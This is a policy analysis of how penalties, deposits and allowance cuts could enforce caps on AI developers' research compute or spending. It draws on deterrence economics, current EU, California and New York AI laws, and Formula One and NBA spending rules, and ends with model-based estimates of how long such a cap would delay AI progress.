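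Marginal deterrence is the idea that punishment should give offenders a reason to stop at a lesser offence. Economists trace it to *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), first published in 1970. If a thief would lose a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. If kidnapping carries the same sentence as murder, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim. Similarly, once a developer has decided to pay a flat fine, the fine gives it no reason to limit the breach.

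Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, model offenders who choose how serious an act to commit, when the authorities monitor all acts equally but can punish them differently. The paper finds that penalties for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For more harmful acts, how fast penalties should rise relative to harm depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

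This supports a small tolerance around a spending limit, especially because Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6% even with thorough audits of compute. Without that tolerance, a large flat fine would punish an accidental overrun of 1% as severely as a deliberate overrun of 80%. Cautious developers would stay well below the limit and give up research that the rule allows.

### The day-care experiment

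A fine may also change how people think about the rule. In a field experiment reported in *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of counting, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and left the other four unchanged for comparison. Parents who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child (about $2.70), added to their monthly bill. After twelve weeks, the researchers removed the fine without explanation and kept counting for another four weeks.

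| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres that fined parents for it, and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine suggested that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The other is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they were buying. The data could not show which explanation was right.

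The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They note that many American day-care centres charge a substantial fee that rises with the delay and appear to have few late parents, but they did not test this. Later online surveys did not reproduce the Haifa result. Respondents asked about a similar day-care fine, or a fine for underreporting income tax, said they would comply more, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. They were only saying what they would do, so the surveys are weaker evidence than observations of real parents, but they are still a reason to be careful about generalising from ten centres in one city.

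The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine tried a penalty that grew with the delay. From January 2013, parents paid between €1 and €10 for each quarter of an hour they were late, depending on their income, and the town could exclude the children of repeat offenders. Deschamps and Pénin report in *La construction d'une sanction* (2014) that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from roughly 159 a month to 96. The figure of 159 is an estimate from 11 of the town's 32 centres, and there was no control group. In those 11 centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, although three centres saw an increase.

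The average delay fell only from 14 to 12.9 minutes, so there is little sign that charging by the quarter-hour changed how late the remaining late parents were. The town had also consulted parents for a year and explained how lateness affected staff, which may account for much of the improvement.

AI developers have lawyers and accountants, and guilt probably affects them less than it affects parents, so the other explanation fits them better. A developer that doesn't know how the government would respond to a breach might worry about losing the right to train models. If the law set only a fixed fine of $1 million, the developer would know it could afford to break the rule. The government could avoid giving that assurance by keeping the power to suspend training, as Asnières kept the power to exclude children.

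### Companies that cannot pay and investors who will

Suppose a developer would gain $3.05 billion from a breach, has a 50% chance of being caught, and has assets of $2 billion, which is the most a court could collect. A fine of $6.1 billion then has an expected cost of only $1 billion, well below the gain, and raising the fine to $60 billion would not increase that cost.

Some developers might be able to pay a fine only if they won the race. If a losing developer paid nothing, the fine would have to be about $6.4 billion to deter the breach even if detection were certain, roughly twice as much as before. A company close to bankruptcy has the least to fear from a fine, because it may fail anyway and a breach could save it.

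It can be hard to find out how much an offender could pay, a problem that a survey of enforcement theory by Polinsky and Steven Shavell discusses under the heading of costly observation of wealth. It could be particularly hard for AI companies, because they rent many of their chips and their most valuable asset may be an unreleased model, which a government worried about dangerous AI would be unlikely to want to auction. A large group could also place its riskiest research in a subsidiary with few assets. To help prevent this, a spending rule could make the parent company pay, using a definition from existing law. California's SB 53, as given in ETO AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, even through intermediaries.

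Wealthy investors make a large fine easier to collect, but they also let a developer treat a small one as an ordinary expense. If breaking the limit gains $3.05 billion, investors have a good reason to cover a $2 billion fine. They should refuse if they expect a fine of $4 billion. But fines usually come after the breach, when the research has already produced a better model and the company may be worth far more. Investors would then rather pay than let the company collapse. Managers who expect this rescue will worry less about the fine when deciding whether to break the limit.

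### When a flat fine is enough

A flat fine gives developers no reason to exceed the limit by any amount if they can pay it and it is larger than the most they could gain, adjusted for the chance of detection. Setting such a fine is difficult because the regulator must estimate the value of the prize, which in the example changed the necessary fine by a factor of eight.

Flat fines also suit breaches that don't vary in degree, such as failing to register a data centre or refusing to let an auditor in. Like caps, they are practical where inspectors can tell that a developer has passed a limit but not by how much, or where nearly all the danger comes from crossing a particular threshold.

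A regulator can combine the two kinds of penalty. In the example, a flat fine of $1 billion plus 67 cents for each excess dollar would keep developers at $12 billion and make any deliberate breach unattractive. If the prize proved larger than expected, the per-dollar charge would still restrain developers that broke the limit.

### What current AI laws punish

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York set penalties for failing to meet safety and transparency duties. None of them limits R&D spending, in money or in compute, so none of these penalties applies to a developer simply for spending too much.

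*Article 101* of the EU AI Act, as amended up to July 2026, sets the fines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, ignores a request for corrective measures, or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

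California's SB 53 penalizes large frontier developers that fail to publish required documents, make prohibited false or misleading statements, fail to report incidents, or break their own safety frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

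New York's RAISE Act covers much the same conduct. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and a large frontier developer as one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These thresholds determine which companies have duties under the act but do not limit how much compute they use.

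| | EU AI Act, Article 101 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Maximum rises with turnover | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum per violation rises with repetition | No | No | Yes |
| Duration | Affects the amount, up to the maximum | No separate daily charge | Daily charge reported for failing to file a disclosure |
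| Maximum rises with excess R&D spending | No | No | No |

RAISE also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts and to pay a share of the cost of running the law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. At that rate, a developer that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000.

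These sums are small for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so New York's $3 million maximum would pay for about two hours of that work. The European maximum, 3% of annual turnover, would be nearly $1 billion for Anthropic if its revenue in the second half of the year only matched the first. That would cover about a month of the same spending, but it is still less than a third of the gain from breaking the limit in the three-developer example.

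Turnover is also an imperfect measure of a company's stake in the race. The European maximum fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags when a company's sales are growing fast. It is also higher for a company that sells many other products than for a start-up that spends the same amount on AI research.

Earlier drafts of the American laws set higher penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. RAISE originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1422 (Violations)*, 2026). The closest precedent for a penalty linked to research spending is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes penalties of up to 10% of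 compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $500 million training run, that would have meant up to $50 million and then $150 million. These fines would have been larger for expensive models, but they would not have limited what developers could spend. Lawmakers who reduced penalties of $10 million would probably resist the billions that the example requires.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these penalties. New York cannot impose its penalties until January, and the Commission gained its power to fine these providers only on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases,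 the same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely. A developer cannot avoid such an order by paying, but it could continue to use the model for its own research.

### Daily penalties, deposits and other sanctions

A daily penalty gives a developer a reason to end a breach quickly. It suits duties that a company can fulfil at any time, such as filing a report or admitting an inspector, but fits a spending limit less well. A developer that spent $22.5 billion evenly over a year would pass the $12 billion limit after about 195 days. A penalty of $18 million for each of the remaining 170 days would cancel the developer's gain. But if the developer stayed just below the limit for most of the year and used the extra compute in the last ten days, it would pay only $180 million. Preventing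 this would require a daily penalty that depends on how far the developer is over the limit.

A deposit deals with companies that might be unable to pay later. Each developer would give the regulator money or government bonds at the start of the year and lose some or all of it after a breach. The regulator would not have to search for assets or wait for investors to rescue the company. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit in the example would need to be at least $6.1 billion, the same as the flat fine. If the developer lost the whole deposit for any breach, it would again have no reason to stop once it had gone over the cap. If it instead lost $1.33 for each dollar over the cap, it would still have a reason to stop as long as some of the deposit remained. Smaller developers would struggle to afford deposits of this size, though they could keep the interest and post less if their research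 budgets were small.

Executive liability would penalize the people who make the decision. A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, while a manager may care more about prestige or a bonus for releasing the best model. Personal fines, bans from running a company or prison could deter such a manager even if the company had nothing left to seize. Becker preferred fines to prison when offenders can pay, because a fine transfers money while prison uses up resources. Executives could escape personal fines if their company reimbursed them, so the law would have to forbid that. They could also avoid learning about a breach, but ignorance would be harder to claim if the chief executive had to sign each compute report and faced penalties for knowingly false statements.

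Finally, a regulator could reduce a developer's future allowance. Formula One's governing body similarly cut the Red Bull team's permitted aerodynamic testing after the team exceeded the sport's cost cap. Suppose an AI developer may use 150,000 chips for research in a year but uses 180,000. Deducting the excess from the next year's allowance would leave it with 120,000. The penalty grows with the breach, and investors cannot buy back the lost allowance.

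A one-for-one deduction is probably too lenient. It works like an interest-free loan of compute, and research done a year earlier is worth more in a race. Deducting two chips for every excess chip would reduce the next year's allowance to 90,000. But an excess of 75,000 chips would use up the whole allowance, so any further excess would go unpunished unless the deduction continued into later years. If the cap limited spending instead of chips and computing became 30% cheaper each year, even a one-for-one deduction would remove about 1.4 times as much compute as the developer had gained.

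This sanction deters only developers that expect to need their future allowance. A developer that believed it could automate AI research within months and then stay ahead might give up next year's research for a faster start. Quarterly limits would make the deduction take effect sooner, and a power to stop the excess research immediately would reduce what the developer gains from the breach.

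## What cost caps and luxury taxes have done in sport

In some professional sports, rivals limit their own spending. Formula One motor racing has capped its teams' budgets since 2021, and the National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's main basketball league, has taxed high payrolls since the early 2000s. Both rules limit or tax spending, but Formula One also restricts each team's wind-tunnel tests and computer simulations of airflow, which is closer to a cap on R&D compute. Sports officials designed these rules for sport, so applying them to AI developers is an analogy.

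### Formula One's cost cap

The FIA, Formula 1's governing body, sets the current cap in its *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026). A team may spend $215 million in a year with up to 24 races, plus $1.8 million for each additional race, with adjustments for inflation. According to Barretto's *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* (2026), the cap started at $145 million in 2021 and fell to $135 million by 2023. Barretto calls the rise to $215 million roughly neutral because the cap now covers more, including the yearly depreciation of teams' equipment, which used to fall under a separate limit on investment.

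Formula 1's cost cap covers most of what makes a car faster, including design, manufacturing and testing. It excludes marketing, property, legal work, and the pay of drivers and each team's three other highest-paid staff, so a rich team can still outbid its rivals for a star driver or a technical director. An AI spending cap that excluded researchers' pay would likewise let rich developers outbid their rivals for top researchers.

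Several of the accounting rules deal with tricks that an AI developer could also try. A team cannot move its costs to a sister company, because it must add the Formula One costs of related companies to its own. If it buys something from a related company at a discount, it must count the higher of the price paid and the fair value. A similar rule for AI would cover cloud computing that a developer bought at a discount from a company in its own group. Research costs count in the year the team incurs them, even if only a later car benefits.

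Each team files an interim report and a full-year report. The team principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director sign a declaration that the figures are accurate, and the team's owner also signs the full-year declaration. The team's auditor must assess the full-year report. Teams must keep their records, including emails, for five reporting periods. Rivals can file complaints, and the FIA may tell every team each competitor's headcount and total pay, which makes a suspiciously large workforce easier to spot.

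The penalties depend on how far a team exceeds the cap.

| Breach | Penalty the judges normally impose | What they may add |
|---|---|---|
| Overspend of less than 2% | Fine | Reprimand, loss of points, less testing, a lower cap in later years |
| Overspend of 2% or more | Fine and loss of points in the teams' championship | Suspension from races, exclusion from the championship, less testing, a lower cap |
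| Failure to submit full accounts | Loss of points in the teams' championship | Fine and the other serious penalties |

At the current cap, the 2% threshold is $4.3 million. The regulations do not fix the size of a fine or points deduction, and a panel of independent judges decides each case. For a small overspend, the FIA can instead offer a settlement in which the team admits the breach and gives up its right to appeal. A team that misses the deadline for paying a fine cannot race until it pays.

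### The Red Bull case

In the cap's first year, the Red Bull team reported costs of £114.3 million against a cap of £118.0 million. The FIA found that the team had wrongly left out £5.6 million, including some costs for catering, travel, bonuses and spare parts. According to Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty*, the corrected total was £1.864 million over the cap, or 1.6%. If Red Bull had accounted for a tax credit correctly, the overspend would have been £433,000, or 0.37%. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith.

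Under a settlement in October 2022, Red Bull paid a $7 million fine and lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing allowance for 12 months. The fine was worth roughly £6 million at the time, about three times the overspend, or 14 times after accounting for the tax credit. But the fine probably had little effect on the car, because fines do not count towards the cap. Red Bull could pay it without cutting its development budget, as long as its owner was willing to provide the money.

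The testing cut was harder to make up for, because Red Bull could not buy back the lost hours. Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* predicted a severe impact, since the team already had less wind-tunnel time than its rivals. Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, even though the cut applied for most of that season. It lost the teams' title to McLaren in 2024, and the reduced testing may have contributed, because teams design much of each car during the season before. But McLaren was also improving quickly, so the results alone cannot show how much the penalty mattered.

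The most painful penalty would have been a loss of points. Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen had won the 2021 drivers' title in the final race, and a deduction might have changed the result. According to Motor Sport, the settlement ruled this out. The decision came ten months after the season ended. A similarly slow investigation of an AI developer would penalize it only after it had the better model. If the developer's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would also have more than three times as many chips by then.

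### More testing for weaker teams

Formula One gives weaker teams more aerodynamic testing. The FIA multiplies a basic allowance by a percentage that depends on each team's championship position. When Red Bull received its penalty, the leading team got 70% of the basic allowance, and each place below that added five percentage points, up to 115% for the tenth team. The penalty cut Red Bull's share from 70% to 63%, so the tenth team could do about 83% more testing than Red Bull. Engine manufacturers that fall behind can also receive extra development rights and permission to spend more.

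This scale is probably the closest sporting parallel to a compute cap, because it directly limits a research input, including the computing that teams use to simulate airflow. If a regulator gave AI developers a basic allowance of 150,000 research chips and used the same percentages, the leader could use 105,000 chips and the fourth-placed developer 127,500. The leader would slow down most, and its rivals could catch up more easily.

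Formula One wants weaker teams to catch up because close races attract viewers. In AI, catching up could be dangerous, since the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that developers take more risks when they are nearly equal. Developers could also manipulate their ranking more easily than racing teams can. A racing team has to show its speed in public to win points, but a developer could keep its best model secret and claim the larger allowance meant for weaker competitors.

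Even in racing, officials disagree about whether the cap is worth the trouble. In May 2025 the FIA's president, Mohammed Ben Sulayem, complained that the cap was "just giving the FIA a headache" and said he did not see the point of it. Smith (2025), in *FIA president open to scrapping 'headache' F1 cost cap*, reports that he was considering removing it. The FIA kept the cap and rewrote the rules for 2026. Barretto says everyone involved agreed the cap had been a success, but he was writing for Formula One's own website. The president's remarks are evidence that a cap is tiresome to run, but they do not show whether it works.

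Smith also mentions that Haas, one of the smaller teams, had only recently spent up to the cap for the first time, after finding a new sponsor. Until then the cap had restrained Haas's richer rivals but not Haas. In Che and Gale's model, a cap can lead weaker competitors to spend more because it improves their chance of winning. The cap may have had this effect on Haas, although the sponsor's money is a simpler explanation.

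### How the NBA's luxury tax works

The NBA has a salary cap, but its rules let teams exceed it in many ways. The luxury tax starts higher, at 121.5% of the salary cap. *CBA 101* (Marks, 2026) puts the tax line for the 2026–27 season at a payroll of $200.4 million. Above that line, the tax rate rises with each additional $6.06 million or so of payroll. Teams that exceeded the line in at least three of the previous four seasons pay higher repeat rates.

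| Payroll above the line, millions of dollars | Tax per dollar, standard | Tax per dollar, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6.06 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 6.06 to 12.13 | $1.25 | $3.25 |
| 12.13 to 18.19 | $3.50 | $5.50 |
| 18.19 to 24.26 | $4.75 | $6.75 |
| 24.26 to 30.32 | $5.25 | $7.25 |
| Each further step | 50 cents more | 50 cents more |

In Marks's example, the Orlando Magic are $17.44 million over the luxury tax line. They owe $6.06 million on the first step, $7.58 million on the second and $18.58 million on the remaining $5.31 million, a total of $32.2 million. The salaries above the line therefore cost Orlando almost $50 million including tax. A team paying the repeat rates would owe $67.1 million in tax on the same payroll.

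A team that crosses the tax line also loses a fixed sum. The league divides half of the tax equally among the teams that stayed below the line, and in 2025–26 each of those 23 teams received $4.8 million. A team one dollar over would have paid a dollar in tax and lost the whole payment. In the early years, teams did not know where the line was until the season had ended. ShamSports' *Luxury Tax* describes how the San Antonio Spurs once exceeded it by $187,000 and lost a share worth roughly $15 million. Since 2005, the league has announced the line in advance.

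In March 2026, 14 of the 30 NBA teams were less than $1.2 million below the luxury tax line and none was less than $2.2 million above it, according to the payrolls in Sports Business Classroom's *NBA 2025-26 Luxury Tax Tracker*. This cluster is very unlikely to have arisen by chance, and it suggests that many teams choose their payroll to avoid the tax.

Many NBA teams wait until late to cut their payroll and reduce their luxury tax. CBS Sports' *NBA trade deadline* counted 14 teams above the tax line in January 2026, but only seven finished the season there. The total projected tax bill fell from $452 million in Third Apron's *The 2026 Luxury Tax and Why Some Teams Could Wait* to $223 million in Hoops Rumors' *Projected NBA Taxpayers for 2025/26* (2026). The Cleveland Cavaliers cut about $16 million from their payroll and saved more than $95 million in tax, or nearly $6 for each dollar cut.

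The NBA calculates its luxury tax from each team's payroll at its last regular-season game, so a team can use an expensive squad for months and then reduce its tax by trading players away before that date. An AI levy based on the number of research chips in use on December 31 would have the same problem. Charging for all the compute used during the year would avoid it.

### Aprons that take away team-building rights

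Some owners were rich enough to treat the tax as a cost of winning. The Golden State Warriors spent a record $346 million on salaries and luxury tax in 2022–23, Front Office Sports reports. In response, the NBA's 2023 labour agreement set stricter limits, called aprons. Teams that exceed them lose some of their ways to acquire players. For 2026–27, the first apron is $209.0 million and the second is $221.7 million.

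Above the first apron, a team cannot take on more salary in a trade than it gives up. Above the second, it also cannot combine several players' salaries to trade for one star or include cash in a trade. Hoops Rumors' *Tax Aprons* (2025) adds that a team that finishes a season above the second apron cannot trade its first-round pick (its right to choose a new player) in the draft seven years away. If the team exceeds the second apron again in at least two of the next four seasons, that pick moves to the end of the round.

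Only Cleveland was above the second apron in March 2026, and the New York Knicks were about $400,000 below it. By July, ESPN expected no team to start the next season above it, according to Basket USA's *Le « second apron » fait si peur que personne ne le dépasse…*. Six teams were between the two aprons, including the Knicks, the reigning champions, who were only $0.8 million below the second. Their owner called crossing it suicidal. The Oklahoma City Thunder, champions the year before, saved $224 million in salaries and tax by trading away three players. Basket USA concludes that the second apron has become a hard cap in practice.

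Losing rights probably deters rich teams more than taxes do, but the NBA also raised its highest tax rates in 2025–26, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Executives do complain about the restrictions themselves. Brad Stevens, who runs the Boston Celtics' basketball operations, said the second apron had limited the "tools" his team could use (ABC13's *NBA free agency*).

The players' union opposes the apron system, which makes it harder for successful teams to keep their players. Golden State's general manager, Mike Dunleavy Jr., took the second apron as a compliment, saying, "They're making rules to prevent you from succeeding."

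There is also evidence of cheating. A reporter accused the Los Angeles Clippers of getting around the salary cap to pay Kawhi Leonard. EssentiallySports' *30 NBA Teams Get Crucial Update on Rosters* refers to the team's later punishment for circumvention and an investigation of a Milwaukee Bucks contract. NBA salaries are public and the league has only 30 teams, so hidden payments should be easier to find there than misused chips in a developer's data centres.

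### Baseball and European football

Major League Baseball's competitive balance tax is much milder than the NBA's, where rates for repeat payers start at 300%. In 2026 it applies to payrolls above $244 million. A team pays 20% of the excess in its first year over that threshold, 30% in the second consecutive year and 50% from the third. Surcharges raise the top rate to 110% for a repeat payer more than $60 million over, and a team at least $40 million over moves down ten places in the draft. The Los Angeles Dodgers won the championship in 2024 and 2025 while paying more than $100 million in tax each year, so these rates do not stop a rich team that expects to win from overspending.

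UEFA, which runs European club football, lets clubs in its competitions spend up to 70% of their income on wages for players and coaches, transfer fees and agents. A club with €1 billion in income can spend €700 million, while one with €100 million can spend only €70 million. The limit may prevent clubs from ruining themselves financially, but it preserves the advantage of the richest.

A similar rule for AI would loosen quickly. In the first half of 2025, 70% of Anthropic's revenue was about $0.8 billion, less than the $1.2 billion or more that it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. A year later, the same percentage was $11.4 billion, almost twice the $5.9 billion it spent on such compute. The rule would have required the company to cut this spending sharply in 2025 but not in 2026. It would also have given the company another reason to increase its sales.

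### Less spending and closer competition

The NBA's luxury tax changes which teams employ the expensive players but cannot do much to reduce what the league spends in total. When Cleveland cut its payroll, other teams took on some of its players. Under the labour agreement, players as a group receive between 49% and 51% of the league's basketball income. To enforce this, the league withholds 10% of their salaries during the season, and in 2025–26 it returned $317 million of that money to the teams. Total salaries still rose from $5.1 billion to $5.6 billion in a year. An AI levy would come with no guaranteed level of spending, so it could reduce total research spending, but the NBA's experience is not evidence that it would.

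Eight teams paid $525 million in tax in 2023–24, according to Front Office Sports' *The NBA's Highest Spending Teams Are Struggling This Postseason*, compared with $223 million from seven teams in 2025–26. Some of the decline reflects lower rates near the line. The league cut the standard rate on the first step from $1.50 to $1.00 and on the second from $1.75 to $1.25, and raised the rates on higher steps. In an example from the labour agreement, a team $15 million over the line would have paid $28.75 million in 2023–24 but $24 million under the new rates and slightly wider steps. The fall in tax revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much teams have cut their payrolls, and the cluster of teams just below the line is better evidence of restraint.

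The evidence on closer competition is weaker. The NBA's commissioner, Adam Silver, points to eight different champions in eight years and says the system is working incredibly well. But five of those titles came before the second apron existed, so the apron cannot explain most of the variety. Teams that did not win a playoff game paid nearly half of the tax in 2023–24, which suggests that reducing payroll gaps may change results less than one would expect.

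In Formula One, Red Bull's best season came in the third year of the cap, and McLaren overtook it the year after. New rules on car design had also given every team a fresh start in 2022, so neither result is good evidence about the cap. These comparisons come from league statements and press reports rather than controlled studies. A stronger test would follow similar leagues with and without a cap, or compare teams that a new limit restricted with teams already below it.

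Closer results would not show that Formula 1's cost cap had slowed technical progress, which is the effect that matters for AI. The FIA lists the cap's aims as competitive balance, fairness and the financial stability of the teams. Teams can decide how to spend their money within the cap, and they use that freedom to make their cars faster. An AI developer under a spending cap would have the same reason to get more research out of each dollar.

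### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A sports league decides who may compete, and every team that enters the Formula One championship agrees to the FIA's financial rules and their penalties. An AI developer doesn't need anyone's permission to train a model. A government could introduce licences, but they would cover only the developers within its reach.

A league also controls what its teams compete for. The FIA can deduct points and the NBA can freeze a draft pick because points and picks exist only under their rules. AI developers compete for customers, investment and AI capability itself. A government could stop a company from selling a model built by breaking a limit, but the company would still know how to build it.

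A sport can easily exclude a team that cheats, because a racing car has no use outside races, but a banned AI developer could continue its research in private. The nearest equivalent to exclusion might be to cut off the developer's access to chips, since a few companies supply most of them and run the largest data centres. This would depend on the cooperation of those companies, some of which own shares in the developers they would have to cut off.

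Sports teams need their rivals, because a team that bankrupted all the others would have nobody to race. This helps explain why every Formula One team approved the cap, as the FIA's *Cost Cap Administration* reports. An AI developer, however, could sell its models without competitors. Developers do have reasons to accept a common limit, since they share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe and, in the Tullock contest, each profits when all cut spending equally. But each would still gain from the collapse of its rivals.

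Sports audiences also pay to see relative performance. If every Formula One car were a second slower per lap, the races would be just as close. Silver calls a league "in essence zero-sum", because a player who leaves one team joins another. AI customers care how good a model is, not only whether it beats its rivals, so a limit that slowed every developer would leave them with worse models than they would otherwise have. The risks to everyone else also depend on what the models can do. The public therefore has a stronger reason to limit AI research than to limit racing budgets, but AI developers have a weaker reason than racing teams to agree on limits among themselves.

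Finally, sport starts again every season. Losing a draft pick or some testing time matters to a team because it expects to compete for years. A developer that expected to win the AI race for good would care much less about a cut to next year's allowance.

A government that had decided to impose a limit could still usefully copy Formula One's signed accounts and its treatment of discounts within a group. It could also borrow the idea behind the aprons and bar a developer that exceeded the limit from buying smaller AI companies, winning public contracts or opening new data centres. A ban on new data centres would take time to affect research, though, so it could not replace an order to stop the excess computing.

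## How much a limit would slow AI, and what research would remain

Estimates of how much a limit would slow AI come from models of how AI capabilities grow with compute, and nearly all are for limits on compute rather than spending. Spending caps in sport offer little guidance on this question.

### Why halving compute need not halve progress

Each step up in AI capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months and a rule cuts it in half. The developer then has the compute it had six months earlier. If its compute keeps doubling every six months, it reaches each later step about six months late but advances as fast as before.

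Comparisons between the US and China give a similar range. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an IFP estimate that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which alone should put the US developers about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of compute means a delay of a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or roughly four to seven months per halving.

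Better algorithms also make up for lost compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer that lost half its compute would make up for it through better algorithms in under eight months.

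That calculation assumes that the limit doesn't slow algorithmic progress. A cap on R&D compute probably would, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, but the evidence conflicts on how much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past innovations could have been developed under various compute limits. Doubling the limit changes the count only slightly, and the paper concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used to train frontier models in 2025 might slow it that much. But the count shows only whether an innovation was possible under a limit, and a developer that can run fewer experiments may take longer to find it.

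*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to expect a larger effect. Algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms raise capabilities only while compute grows enough to use them, so progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. Developers short of compute would also have little reason to look for methods that work only at large scale, and no way to test them.

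Forecasters usually summarize the effect of compute on the pace of AI research as a single number. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, which implies that halving compute slows research by 29%. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI models build better AI models) about five times faster. On that estimate, halving compute would slow the explosion by 38%.

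### Estimates of the delay

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would cut capabilities work at their example company from 66% of its compute to 15%. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable regime. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

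The AI Futures Project's projections for its stricter August rule have similar weaknesses. The project assumes the rule begins once AI can fully automate software engineering, and it relies on two forecasters' best guesses about how fast AI would progress without the rule.

An independent model comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In their model,

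time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A measures how good the algorithms are. λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The function F converts compute and algorithms into a time horizon. If E stops growing, progress gradually fades because each improvement makes the next one harder. Over time, the growth rate of the time horizon becomes proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

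As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms across sizes. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence limited. They then applied their forecasting model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The projected arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033, and the delay for 80% reliability was seven years. These projections rest on trends up to 2025, so the lengths of the delays are more useful than the specific dates.

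Neither these researchers nor Gan calculated the effect of a 15% cap, but their equations can be used to do so. The table uses the equations from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which start from a research share of 50%.

| Source | Cut in research share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's estimate | To 15% from January 2027 | About 12 months |
| Gan's equations | From 50% to 15% | 7 months |
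| Model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute doubling every 6 months | From 66% to 15% | 13 months in the long run |
| Same model, compute doubling every 12 months | From 66% to 15% | 26 months in the long run |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Gan takes the speed of unrestricted progress from the AI Futures Project, so his model is not an independent check. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is always the bottleneck in research, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the event Dean and Larsen want to delay. A cap of this kind would probably delay AI progress by between six months and two years, if companies obey it and the models are roughly right.

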